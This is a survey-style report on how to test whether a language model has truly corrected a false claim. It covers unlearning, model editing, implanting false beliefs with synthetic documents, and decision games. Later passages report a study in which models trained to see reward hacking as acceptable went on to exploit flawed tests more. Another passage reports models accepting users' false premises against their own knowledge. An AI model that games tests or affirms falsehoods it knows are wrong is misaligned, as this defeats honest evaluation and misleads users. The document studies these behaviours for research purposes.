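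A model can learn the correct facts and still repeat the false claim. *OFFSIDE* (2025) is a benchmark for removing misinformation from models that process images and text. One model that was taught the correct facts without any unlearning beforehand scored 9.26 for factual accuracy on them, but still scored 8.36 on the material it was supposed to forget, where lower is better. When unlearning came before the same teaching, four of the five methods left the second score between 7.87 and 8.49, and the fifth lowered it to 4.55. A tester should therefore measure separately how often the model states the truth and how often it repeats the false claim.

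### Who decides what is true

In a test of erasure, a reference model retrained without the data shows what the model would output if it had never seen that data. In a test of correction, the reference model can be wrong. It learns from any false documents the developer missed. If the developer leaves out every report about the old mayor, it may name an even earlier one. It can also invent a conviction for Ana, as the original model did. A corrected model could match such a reference exactly and still make false statements.

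Triantafillou and colleagues suggest using a model trained on the correct facts from the start as the reference for an edited model. This is a better standard, but building it takes just as much compute, and someone still has to decide which facts are correct.

Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, on the kind of evidence a scientific article or Wikipedia would require. "Libras have friendly personalities" is therefore false, even though astrologers may believe it. Even with this rule, an outside checker who compared one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions disagreed with the researchers on 7% of them. A second outsider answered 250 questions with access to the internet, and the researchers marked 6% of the answers false. They suspect that some of these disagreements were the outsiders' own mistakes. On general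 questions like these, a pass mark much above 95% would partly be a test of whether the model agrees with whoever wrote the answer key.

For a claim about a person, the best evidence is usually a record from the responsible authority, such as an extract from the criminal register. The person's own word isn't always enough, since a politician may deny a real conviction. Article 18 of the GDPR lets the person require the company to restrict its use of contested data while it checks their accuracy, so abstaining is a sensible temporary target. If reliable sources still conflict after the check, the model can report who claims what or continue to abstain.

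A retracted paper's main claim may still be true, for example if the journal retracted the paper for plagiarism. In that case, the model should stop presenting the paper as good evidence, but it should not start asserting that the claim is false.

### Scores borrowed from model editing

Researchers who edit facts in models usually report three scores, which Triantafillou and colleagues describe as requirements for a good edit. Efficacy measures whether the model gives the new answer to the questions used for the edit. Generalisation measures whether it also gives that answer to rephrased versions of those questions. Specificity measures whether unrelated facts stay the same, and researchers often test it on neighbouring facts.

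In a correction for Ana, efficacy would be the share of direct questions that the model answers by saying she has a clean record. Generalisation would cover questions such as "Does the accountant Ana Verel have a criminal past?" The most important neighbouring fact is Dorian Pell's conviction, which the model could easily lose if it learns to avoid the word "fraud" whenever the trial comes up.

Unlearning papers sometimes keep the names and change the meaning. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, define efficacy as the average probability that the model still gives the original answer $y$ to a question $x$ in the forget set $F$:

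$$\text{Eff}=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(x,y)\in F}P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the weights after unlearning. A high efficacy is good in an editing paper and bad in this one. Their method also redirects each question to a neutral target, such as the marker that ends an answer, and not to the truth. A perfect score can therefore mean that the model stops before it has answered at all.

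The results for 1,000 facts in Llama 3.2 3B show a trade-off between the three scores. On one dataset, ZeroUnlearn's version for large forget sets cut efficacy from 22.1 to 0.0 and the same measure for rephrased questions from 19.6 to 5.1, but accuracy on neighbouring facts also fell from 20.6 to 12.4. AlphaEdit, an editing method, kept more of the neighbouring facts (15.7) but left more of the targets recoverable by rephrasing (10.2). On a second dataset, ZeroUnlearn reduced efficacy only from 33.8 to 25.3. A company that corrects a claim should report the probabilities of both the true and the false answer, because the false answer can become less likely without the true one becoming more likely.

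### Scoring closeness to a refusal

*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) takes a different approach to false information by filtering users' questions. A small separate model converts every forget request and every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a question is similar enough to any stored request, the system returns a stock refusal such as "I don't know". Otherwise the language model answers normally. In a test that added requests from three people at a time, each batch took about 0.04 seconds on average to add.

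Bae and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, using all 817 questions as forget requests. They measured how closely each answer resembled the nearest of a set of refusals. They decided against measuring how far the new answers were from the known false ones, because a model could do well by giving a different false answer.

By this measure, the filter raised the score of Llama 2 7B from 0.54 to 0.99, and training the model to refuse raised it to 0.98. But the refusal training also lowered the model's score on harmless questions that resemble the blocked ones from 0.70 to 0.03. The filter lowered that score only to 0.59, though it still seems to have blocked some harmless questions.

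The researchers' objection to the obvious score is sound, but their replacement gives a correct answer less credit than a refusal. A model that explains that breaking a mirror has no effect on luck scores worse than one that outputs "I don't know". TruthfulQA supplies true and false reference answers for every question, so they could have directly scored whether each answer was true. A filter that returns only refusals would have done badly on that score.

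Lin and colleagues had faced a related problem with their own measure. They count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. Their human participant answered 94% of the questions truthfully and 87% both truthfully and informatively. For the best model in 2021, a version of GPT-3, the figures were 58% and 21%. Most of the model's truthful answers were therefore uninformative, which the truthfulness score alone would not have shown.

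### Climate misinformation

An early test of unlearning on false claims used separate scores for agreeing with the truth and contradicting it. In *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024) collected true and false statements about climate change and had GPT-4 write a question for each. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the false statements and then tried to correct the model. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer and labelled it the same, contradictory, or different but not contradictory. The table gives the percentages for questions whose reference answer was a true statement.

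| Model | Same as the truth | Contradicts it | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.7 | 6.4 | 33.9 |
| After training on false claims | 31.4 | 41.6 | 27.0 |
| Repaired by training on true claims | 59.2 | 17.6 | 23.2 |
| Repaired by gradient ascent with a retain term | 41.1 | 11.2 | 47.7 |
| Repaired by gradient ascent alone | 24.2 | 44.9 | 30.9 |
| Given true statements to consult | 59.4 | 22.7 | 17.9 |

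Fore and colleagues conclude that unlearning false examples reduces harmful answers more than training on true ones. The figures support this for gradient ascent with a retain term, which left the fewest contradictions. But nearly half of that model's answers neither matched the truth nor contradicted it. Training on true claims was better at replacing false answers with true ones, and it restored the model's original rate of true answers.

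The false training had been hard to notice from outside because the model still answered questions on other subjects about as well as before. Some of its new errors were crude, such as replying "Global warming is a hoax" to a question about causes. Others looked like ordinary answers, such as putting the rise in sea level since 1993 at 4.2 millimetres, when the true figure is about 100 millimetres.

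Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about other false claims. First, in one of the two source datasets, people had rated whether each statement agreed that climate change is a serious concern. The researchers labelled agreement "true" and disagreement "false", and used GPT-4 to settle the cases on which raters were split, so an exaggerated warning could count as true. Second, Llama had learned about the climate long before the researchers added the false claims. They suggest that it could rely on this knowledge once the claims were removed. A model has no such knowledge when it falsely accuses someone of a crime and that person barely appears in its training data.

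Paul and colleagues have since studied claims that were probably in a model's original training data, including 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. For each claim, they wrote questions in several formats, such as multiple choice and true or false, and divided them into two sets. They used one set for unlearning and tested on both. With gradient ascent and a retain term, OLMo 3 7B's rate of agreement with the retracted papers fell from 87.9% to 44.6% on the set used for unlearning, but only from 84.6% to 78.5% on the other. Unlearning had mostly suppressed particular answers without removing the claims.

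Forgetting did carry over with negative preference optimisation and a retain term on Llama 3 8B. Agreement fell from 84.6% to 33.1% on the unlearned set and from 76.2% to 12.8% on the other set. But the model's score on the general exam MMLU also dropped, from 64.8% to 51.1%. And 12.8% is lower than guessing should score on questions with two to five options, so the model had probably learned to avoid the expected answers or could no longer answer in the right format.

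The models may have failed to forget some claims because a capable model can work out many of the answers from the questions. Before any unlearning, Llama's answers matched the papers on 93.7% of the first set of computer science claims, almost the same as OLMo's, although the researchers had chosen the papers from OLMo's training data. Another possible explanation for Llama's score is that it was also trained on the papers. The test also records only whether the answers stop agreeing with the paper, so it can't show whether a model has learned that the journal retracted the paper.

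### False news in nine languages

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, studied whether a correction in one language reaches the others. They took 100 real news stories and added a falsehood to each, such as a claim that artworks in a museum's AI exhibition contained subliminal messages. They trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B on true articles in English and false ones in a single language, a different one for each copy. When they asked about the stories in that language, at least 60 of the 100 answers repeated the falsehood. The falsehoods also appeared in answers to questions in other languages.

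The researchers tried to remove the falsehoods by gradient ascent on newly written false articles, with true articles as the retain set. When the original false articles were in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers in every language. When the originals were in another language, unlearning in English removed 90% of the false answers to English questions but only 55% of those in the source language. Unlearning in the source language removed 97% of the false answers in that language but increased those in English by 11%. Unlearning in 20 unrelated languages increased false answers by 30% in English and more than doubled them in languages with little training text. Only a mixture of English and the source language removed nearly all the false answers.

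A company that tested only in the language it used for unlearning would have missed most of this. Lizzo and Heck's later experiments with translated facts about fictional authors, described above, also showed that forgetting in one language often doesn't carry over to another.

Lu and Koehn measured only whether the original falsehood appeared. Many of their questions presupposed it, like the one about which "controversial discovery" someone had made about the artworks. GPT-4 would have marked an answer as free of the false information whether the unlearned model invented a different scandal or gave the best possible answer, that there was no such discovery. The 94% and 97% are therefore good evidence that the models stopped asserting the claims, but not that they gave correct answers instead.

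### One hundred answers about Ana Verel

Suppose the company asks its model the same 100 direct questions about whether Ana was convicted of fraud before and after it tries to correct the claim. A person sorts each answer into one of four groups.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts the fraud conviction | 80 | 5 |
| States the truth | 10 | 15 |
| Abstains | 5 | 60 |
| Makes another false claim about her | 5 | 20 |

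The result depends heavily on the score. If only the original claim counts as false, as in the multilingual study, the company has removed 94% of the false answers. By TruthfulQA's definition of truthfulness, which accepts both true answers and abstentions, the model has improved from 15% to 75%. A score like CURaTE's would mostly reflect the rise in abstentions from 5 to 60. But the share of answers that state the truth has risen only from 10% to 15%, which could easily be chance with 100 answers in each round. The rise in other false claims, from 5 to 20, is much too large to be chance.

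Measured against the four targets, the model has nearly stopped asserting the conviction, but it has not met Ana's specification, which allows no such answer in 3,000. It asserted the conviction in 5 of 100 answers, so the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. It abstains in most answers, which would be reasonable if a company had chosen abstention while it checked the facts. It clearly fails to assert the truth, since the specification requires the right answer to at least 95% of direct questions. Whether it would reject a question that presupposes the conviction is unknown, because none of the 100 questions presupposed it.

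The 20 other false claims need a second reading. A claim that Ana was convicted of bribery, or that she has "a criminal past", counts as a failure under her specification, which covers hints as well as the exact claim. If all 20 are like this, a quarter of the model's answers still describe her as a criminal. If they only give her the wrong employer, the harm is much smaller, though the company has new errors to correct.

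The company could defend releasing this model as a stopgap, because a stranger who asks about Ana now gets a false answer 25 times in 100 instead of 85. To correct the claim, it should add training examples that state her record and her part in the trial, then repeat the count with fresh questions. Training on more refusals instead may well eliminate the false answers but also reduce the number of true ones.

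## Testing whether a false claim still affects reasoning and decisions

The company could train its model until it correctly answers every direct question about whether Ana Verel was convicted. But people will also use the model for tasks where nobody asks that question, such as choosing a club treasurer from five candidates. If the model still associates Ana with fraud, it may rank her last without mentioning a conviction. Researchers have mostly studied this problem by changing a fact in a model and checking what else changes.

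### Questions that take more than one step

If a developer edits a model to change its answer for the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with questions that combine two to four facts. After editing with a method called MEMIT, GPT-J, an early model with six billion weights, gave 96.2% of the edited facts correctly. But the share of combined questions it answered correctly fell from 40.5% before editing to 7.0%. Even when the model wrote out its reasoning, the best of the four editing methods tested reached only 19.9%.

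*DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in a widely used set of 3,000 questions from the benchmark, 998 had answers that the edits for other questions made wrong. This affects tests that apply all the edits at once, but not the figures above, because Zhong and colleagues applied each question's edits separately.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. When a footballer changes teams, for example, the league and perhaps the country of residence should change, but the player's mother should not. They checked six things:

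- facts that follow logically from the edit
- two-step questions that start from the edited fact
- two-step questions that end with it
- the same question under another name for the subject
- other correct answers to the same question, such as a person's other siblings
- unrelated facts about the same subject

The evaluation included only edits that had worked and test questions that the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy was still only between 38% and 66%. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, worked better.

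In a sample of 200 failures from an edited LLaMA model, only 20.5% repeated the original answer. The model abstained in 45% and produced new errors or unrelated text in 34.5%.

In late 2026, models still often fail to reason from new facts that they can repeat. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion weights on new facts, which they could then repeat 97–100% of the time. Without writing out any reasoning, the models correctly answered only about 30% of two-step questions that started from a new fact, compared with 51–54% when the questions relied on facts they already knew.

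Shi traced the failure to a difference between stating a fact and using it. Suppose the company has taught its model the name of Corvane's new mayor, and someone asks which party the mayor of Corvane belongs to. To answer correctly, the model needs to represent "the mayor of Corvane" as the new mayor in its middle layers. Fine-tuning mostly changes the layers near the output, so the model can give the new name but may still look up the old mayor's party. After fine-tuning, the internal signals for such phrases in the late layers of one model were closer to the new person or thing than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23%.

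The proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}=\frac{\lVert h_t(d)-e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d)$ is the model's internal signal at layer $t$ after it reads a description such as "the mayor of Corvane", and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's signal at that layer after it reads the new mayor's name. Training with this term raised accuracy on the two-step questions to 62–71%. Most of the edits in these experiments replaced true facts with false ones, so a correction that agrees with the rest of a model's knowledge may spread more easily.

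When a corrected model gets a two-step question wrong, the tester should also ask about each step separately, as *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does. For example, if the question asks which party a city's mayor belongs to and the model doesn't know the new mayor's party, its wrong answer isn't evidence that the correction failed.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

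In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The researchers went beyond short questions to measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training.

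They compared three ways of implanting a claim: a persuasive instruction in the prompt, AlphaEdit (the editing method described in earlier sections), and synthetic document fine-tuning. The last method trains the model on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat the claim as true.

One false claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The prompts and the synthetic documents both led the model to use most of the false claims in such tasks. AlphaEdit mostly did not, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because it makes single-sentence edits, and the researchers had to break a story of several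 paragraphs into many of them.

**Resistance to challenge.** Researchers told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The model given the claim in its prompt often abandoned it, while the model trained on documents containing the claim usually defended it. Having a similarly trained reasoning model think for longer made little difference.

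Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate true from false statements using the model's internal signals. It usually classified the claims implanted by prompts or documents as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They found one for most claims, but not for the most plausible claims implanted with documents. They caution that such a difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claim, because the probe could be detecting something else about the synthetic documents, such as their many expressions of surprise.

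Resistance to challenge was the best test for distinguishing deep from shallow changes, because the prompted model did well on the other tests. The claim's plausibility also mattered. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

These experiments replace true claims with false ones, but their tests can also be used for a correction, which does the opposite. If the company only adds an instruction that Ana has no convictions, the model may follow it in ordinary tasks but drop it when a user insists that she does, so the tester should include users who argue. Training on varied documents about the Pell trial would probably work better than repeating one sentence, since Slocum and colleagues found that document variety mattered a great deal.

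Even a model that passes such tests may not behave as if it held the belief in every situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model could be playing a role, or could hold a belief in some contexts and not others. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) describe a case where this problem appeared only after more training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well without doing the task) as acceptable. The model then expressed this view in answers to direct questions, in related tasks and in debates.

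Models that learn to reward hack often start to misbehave in other ways, and the researchers hoped that the new view would prevent this. But after further training on coding problems with flawed tests, the model misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. Their experiment concerned an attitude rather than a fact about the world, but a company that continues to train a corrected model should still repeat its tests afterwards.

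### A game that turns answers into decisions

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, designed a game in which a decision depends entirely on a model's answers. They first train the model on text that includes false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In the game, a simple program has to pick the capital of France from eight cards with the names of cities, including Paris and Berlin. The program sends the model seven true-or-false questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities. The model never sees all eight cards together, and its training text contains nothing about the game.

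Each city has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. For example, if the pattern for Paris is 1010101, the one for Berlin might be 0110011. The program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single wrong answer never changes the pick. The program can pick Berlin over Paris only if the model gives Berlin's answer to at least three of the four questions on which their patterns differ, or to two if the tie-break favours Berlin.

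Some models tend to answer "true" whatever the question. To cancel this tendency, the researchers ask about each group of four cities, $S$, and also about the other four, $S^c$. They calculate

$$p=\sigma\!\left(\tfrac12\big[\ell(S)-\ell(S^c)\big]\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false", and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A value of at least 0.5 counts as "true".

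Tian and Rizoiu trained a matched control for every model trained on false statements, because further training can damage a model even if all the text is true. Each control was a copy given the same amount and kind of text, but with the true capitals. In one test, a Llama control answered all 12 direct questions correctly but responded to all 768 decision questions by repeating the same passage. In another, false training lowered a model's score on the general exam MMLU by 4.39 percentage points, but its control lost almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference could easily be chance.

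The table gives the main results as percentages, averaged over five training runs. "Asked directly" means the researchers compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals as endings to simple sentences.

| Model | False capital, asked directly | False capital in the game: control | False capital in the game: false training | Game accuracy: control | Game accuracy: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
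| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

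All eight models preferred the false capital almost every time when asked directly, but it won only 2.7–21.3% of the games. The program's error correction doesn't fully explain this, because the smallest model favoured the false capital only 42.4% of the time on a single question that separated the two capitals. One likely reason is that the direct test closely resembles the training sentences, unlike the game's questions. The training text for the two smallest models also still contained 465 true statements about each country, alongside 1,000 false ones.

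Training on the false claim also caused mistakes with no obvious connection to it. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. When some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the answers taken together may best match a third city.

A correct direct answer didn't guarantee a correct decision either. After training on half as many false statements, the two smallest models still favored the true capital when asked directly for 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run. Yet these combinations accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 such games in the next largest. In the smallest model, false training had cut the true capital's average advantage in log-probability per token from 18.4 to 0.15 for these facts. A tester with access to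 the probabilities should record the size of the difference, not just which answer is more probable.

Asking a model to write out its steps can also bring a false fact into the answer. One model trained on false claims about capitals correctly answered "the euro" when asked only for the currency used in France's capital. When the prompt asked it to name the capital first, it answered London and the pound sterling. Across 231 such questions about currencies and continents, three models gave the answer that fit the false capital 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they didn't. Only four of the questions passed all the researchers' checks that the models knew the relevant facts, so these results show that this can happen, but not how often. The tester should try Ana's questions both with and without written reasoning.

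### What happened when the models relearned the truth

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the models. Training them only on statements that left out the affected countries didn't help. After 2,048 updates, the number of prompts that produced a false capital had risen from 121 to 146 out of 165.

In this experiment, the false capitals had replaced every true statement about the affected countries. After 2,048 updates on the true statements, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was only 10.8%, compared with 12.5% for picking a card at random. The matched controls, which had never seen the false capitals, scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

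To check whether any further training would have done this, the researchers compared corrective training with the same number of updates on other text:

$$\Delta=\left(G_P^{\text{true}}-G_P^{\text{other}}\right)-\left(G_A^{\text{true}}-G_A^{\text{other}}\right)$$

$G$ is game accuracy, $P$ stands for the models that had learned the false capitals, and $A$ stands for the controls. The result was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points in the three runs, so correction did much more harm to the models that had learned the false capitals than to the controls.

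The details don't support the conclusion that the false capitals were still influencing the decisions. Before the correction, these models had scored 81.1–93.5% in the game, so most of their decisions were already right. Afterwards, the false capital won only 25 of 825 games. The models answered "true" to about half the questions, whether or not that was correct. They also did badly on questions that placed the true and false capitals in the same group, where both capitals lead to the same answer. The correction seems to have destroyed the models' ability to answer this kind of question, and the direct test didn't detect the damage.

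The result was much milder when the researchers had added false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them. Correction then raised the preference for the true capital to 98.8% in both these models and their controls. Game accuracy for the models that had learned the falsehoods fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, and they did better than the controls in some runs and worse in others. Some traces of the falsehoods remained. The corrected models preferred the true capital by a much smaller margin than the controls did, and when told to use the false capital, they chose it in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for the controls.

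The severe result comes from three runs of one model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers planned to test nine combinations of model and type of fact, but in six of them the models trained on true statements couldn't play the game well enough to start. In two of the other three, some of the controls also fell below the required accuracy after correction, so the failures can't be attributed to the false training. Nobody yet knows how often correction causes this kind of damage in larger models. The company can check its own model with fairly little compute by giving a second copy the same amount of neutral training and comparing the two on ordinary tasks.

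### A false story without its false number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a real false claim. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, but only 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model on these posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, with three runs for each. They then gave each model 12 prompts about the fires, such as a request for a short news briefing. In 15 of their 36 answers, the models trained on the false posts claimed that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three answers after training on the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a tester who searched for 183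 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. The table shows how often the models repeated each part of the claim, with 12 answers per row.

| Number in the training text | Legal wording | Claimed arson arrests | Gave the figure 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
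| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The models learned the two errors independently. One model's answer, that "24 people" had been "arrested for arson", combined the correct number with the false wording, so a check of the number alone would have missed the error.

Decisions based on the number also stayed wrong after most models had stopped giving the exact figure. The researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires and checked whether the answer was above 50 or 100. As training on the false posts continued, answers of 183 fell from 22 to three out of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Many models now answered 133, which is also above both limits. The false posts explain only part of the errors, because models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions and those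 trained on the corrected posts made 48.

### Splitting a claim into its parts

The claim that Ana was convicted of fraud in 2019 also has several parts, and the model could lose one and keep the others. Her specification already counts paraphrases and hints as failures, but a tester who writes 3,000 variations of "Was Ana Verel convicted of fraud?" may never test the other parts. The company should write separate questions and set a separate limit for each part, as in the table below.

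| Part of the claim | Example question | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| What she did | What was Ana Verel's role in the Pell case? | She helped Pell hide the money. |
| Legal status | Has Ana Verel ever been in trouble with the law? | The police charged her, but a court acquitted her. |
| The offence | Has anyone accused Ana Verel of bribery? | Yes, in 2019. |
| The date | What happened to Ana Verel in 2019? | She went to prison. |
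| Consequences | Could Ana Verel take a job that is closed to people with fraud convictions? | No. |

The ranking task needs a different kind of test, since no single ranking is wrong. The company could write five equally good applications for the treasurer's post, one in Ana's name and four in the names of invented accountants, and have the model rank them 200 times, shuffling the names and the order each time. Ana would come last in about 20% of the rankings by chance. More than about 26% would be hard to explain by chance, though the model might also react to her name for reasons unrelated to fraud. It would be better evidence if she came last far more often than she did in rankings by a copy of the model that had never made the accusation, but the company may not have such a copy.

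### When a model knows a claim is false but repeats it

A model can also go along with a user's false claim even though it would correct the claim if asked directly. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested this with 300 false premises. When they asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, it pointed out that the car launched in 2012. But when they put the same request in a prompt about writing a literature review, and told the model what format to use and to stick to what they had outlined, it described the car as debuting in 2008.

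The test covered eight models available in early 2026. When a model corrected a false premise presented alone, it was given up to ten versions of that premise embedded in a task. It failed if it treated the premise as fact in any version. The failure rate ranged from 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 89.6% for GPT-5.1, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 31.0%.

These rates are high because they count the worst of ten attempts. In a separate test using prompts with the full task context, GPT-5.1 accepted 30.0% of the false premises and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4.0%. Many of the prompts also discouraged corrections, for example by asking for no disclaimers. GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of the premises with a 50-word limit alone, and 61.0% when the prompt also said there was no need to verify the basics.

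Chen and colleagues argue that the models still detect the error internally. In Qwen3.5-9B, the false words were about equally surprising to the model with and without the task around them. This is limited evidence, because a true but unusual statement can also be surprising. The models also corrected the same premises when given them alone, which is better evidence that they had the knowledge.

Telling Qwen3.5-9B to check facts restored the correction in 20.5% of the failed cases. Shifting its internal signals towards those that precede a correction raised this to 58.2%, but lowered its score on a general exam from 77.6% to 61.0%.

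Ana's tester should therefore include tasks such as "Write a 50-word introduction for our speaker Ana Verel and mention her 2019 fraud conviction." The tester should also give the model the same task with the names of other accountants who have clean records. If the model adds the invented conviction just as readily for them, the problem is its general tendency to accept what users say, and further training on Ana's record is unlikely to fix that tendency.

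## Why erasure and correction differ in difficulty and in what can be verified

The company can check whether its model states Ana Verel's clean record by asking the model. Asking isn't enough to establish that her address is gone, because a model that never gives the address may still contain it. The table compares these two tasks with a third use of unlearning, stopping a model from helping people make weapons or attack computers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous biological, chemical and cyber-security knowledge.

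| | Erasing a personal detail | Correcting a false claim | Suppressing hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the request names** | One detail about one person | One untrue statement, and usually the truth that should replace it | A broad topic, such as making toxic chemicals |
| **Where it occurs in the training text** | Usually in a few documents, which the developer may not find | Nowhere if the model invented it; in thousands of documents if many people believe it | In textbooks, papers and manuals, most of them harmless |
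| **How far it connects to other knowledge** | A random number hardly at all; an address to a household, a street and a map | To every conclusion someone might draw from it | To most of the science around it |
| **Standard of success** | No feasible method recovers the detail more often than guessing would | The model states the truth and doesn't rely on the false claim in other tasks | The model gives no real help to someone who wants to cause harm |
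| **Desired answer** | "I don't know" | The truth, or "I don't know" if nobody has established it | A refusal, but full answers to ordinary science questions |
| **Access needed to check** | The weights, if outsiders can get them; otherwise the chatbot | The chatbot for direct answers; a comparison model for effects on decisions | The chatbot, the weights if outsiders can get them, and testers with different levels of skill |
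| **What one failure proves** | Someone can still recover the detail, if guessing can't explain the result | The model still makes this error in this situation | Little, if it is one multiple-choice answer; a lot, if it is a working recipe |

### Too few documents, too many or none

Deletion laws usually describe what a company must delete in terms that suit a database, such as all data linked to a user account. Bogen and colleagues point out that training data isn't organised this way, and that even with a perfect search tool, the developer would still have to decide which items count. A company asked to delete pictures of someone, for example, has to decide whether to include family photos and pictures where that person is in the background. It would face the same decision about a club newsletter that prints the addresses of Ana and eleven neighbours.

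Still, a private person's details usually appear in few enough documents that the company can hope to find most of them before training its next model.

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act has requirements for correcting data as well as deleting it. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer could comply by removing the incorrect data and retraining on a corrected version. This would work if the leaked customer list had misprinted Ana's address, but not for the false claim about a fraud conviction, because the training data contains no incorrect statement to replace.

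A popular misconception, by contrast, appears in too many documents to delete. But the truth is usually common in the training text too, as it was in the climate experiments, whereas the company has to supply Ana's clean record itself.

### How far a fact reaches

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, call privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it means removing specific, identifiable data instead of controlling a broad ability. A model that has unlearned how to make a dangerous chemical may be able to work out the method again from the harmless chemistry it kept. Bogen and colleagues note that a high-school chemistry course is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing everything the course covers would be excessive. They also cite an experiment in which further training on harmless, unrelated text restored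 a model's ability to answer questions about biohazards. One explanation, given in the LessWrong forum post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, is that what people see as one ability is not a separate part of the network, so removing it would mean changing much of what the network has learned.

Barez and colleagues are right that a phone number is a much narrower target, since a model could not derive it from general knowledge, but it may still be hard to remove. In the Enron tests, brief further training recovered more than half of the personal details after NPO, and Deeb and Roger recovered most of the pretraining facts they had tried to remove. Barez and colleagues also warn that the law treats deletion as all or nothing, while existing tests can only give probabilities.

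A false claim is hard to remove fully because the model may make other statements that depend on it. If the claim is that Ana was convicted, the model may still give an explanation of why she left a job that only makes sense if the conviction were real, even after it stops stating the claim. No list of such consequences is complete. Jia and colleagues consider a test with questions on everything that a model could infer from a forget set, and conclude that writing one would be as hard as unlearning itself. Tests of a correction are also incomplete. The company can test treasurer rankings and speaker introductions, but people will use the model for tasks the company never thought of. A correction can also make the model worse at tasks it did well before, as happened to the small models that relearned the true capitals.

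### A worst case and an average

The two standards of success have different mathematical forms. Let $M$ be the set of methods that someone could feasibly use to recover Ana's address, $s_m$ the success rate of method $m$, and $s_{\text{guess}}$ the success rate of someone who guesses. Erasure requires

$$\max_{m\in M} s_m\le s_{\text{guess}}$$

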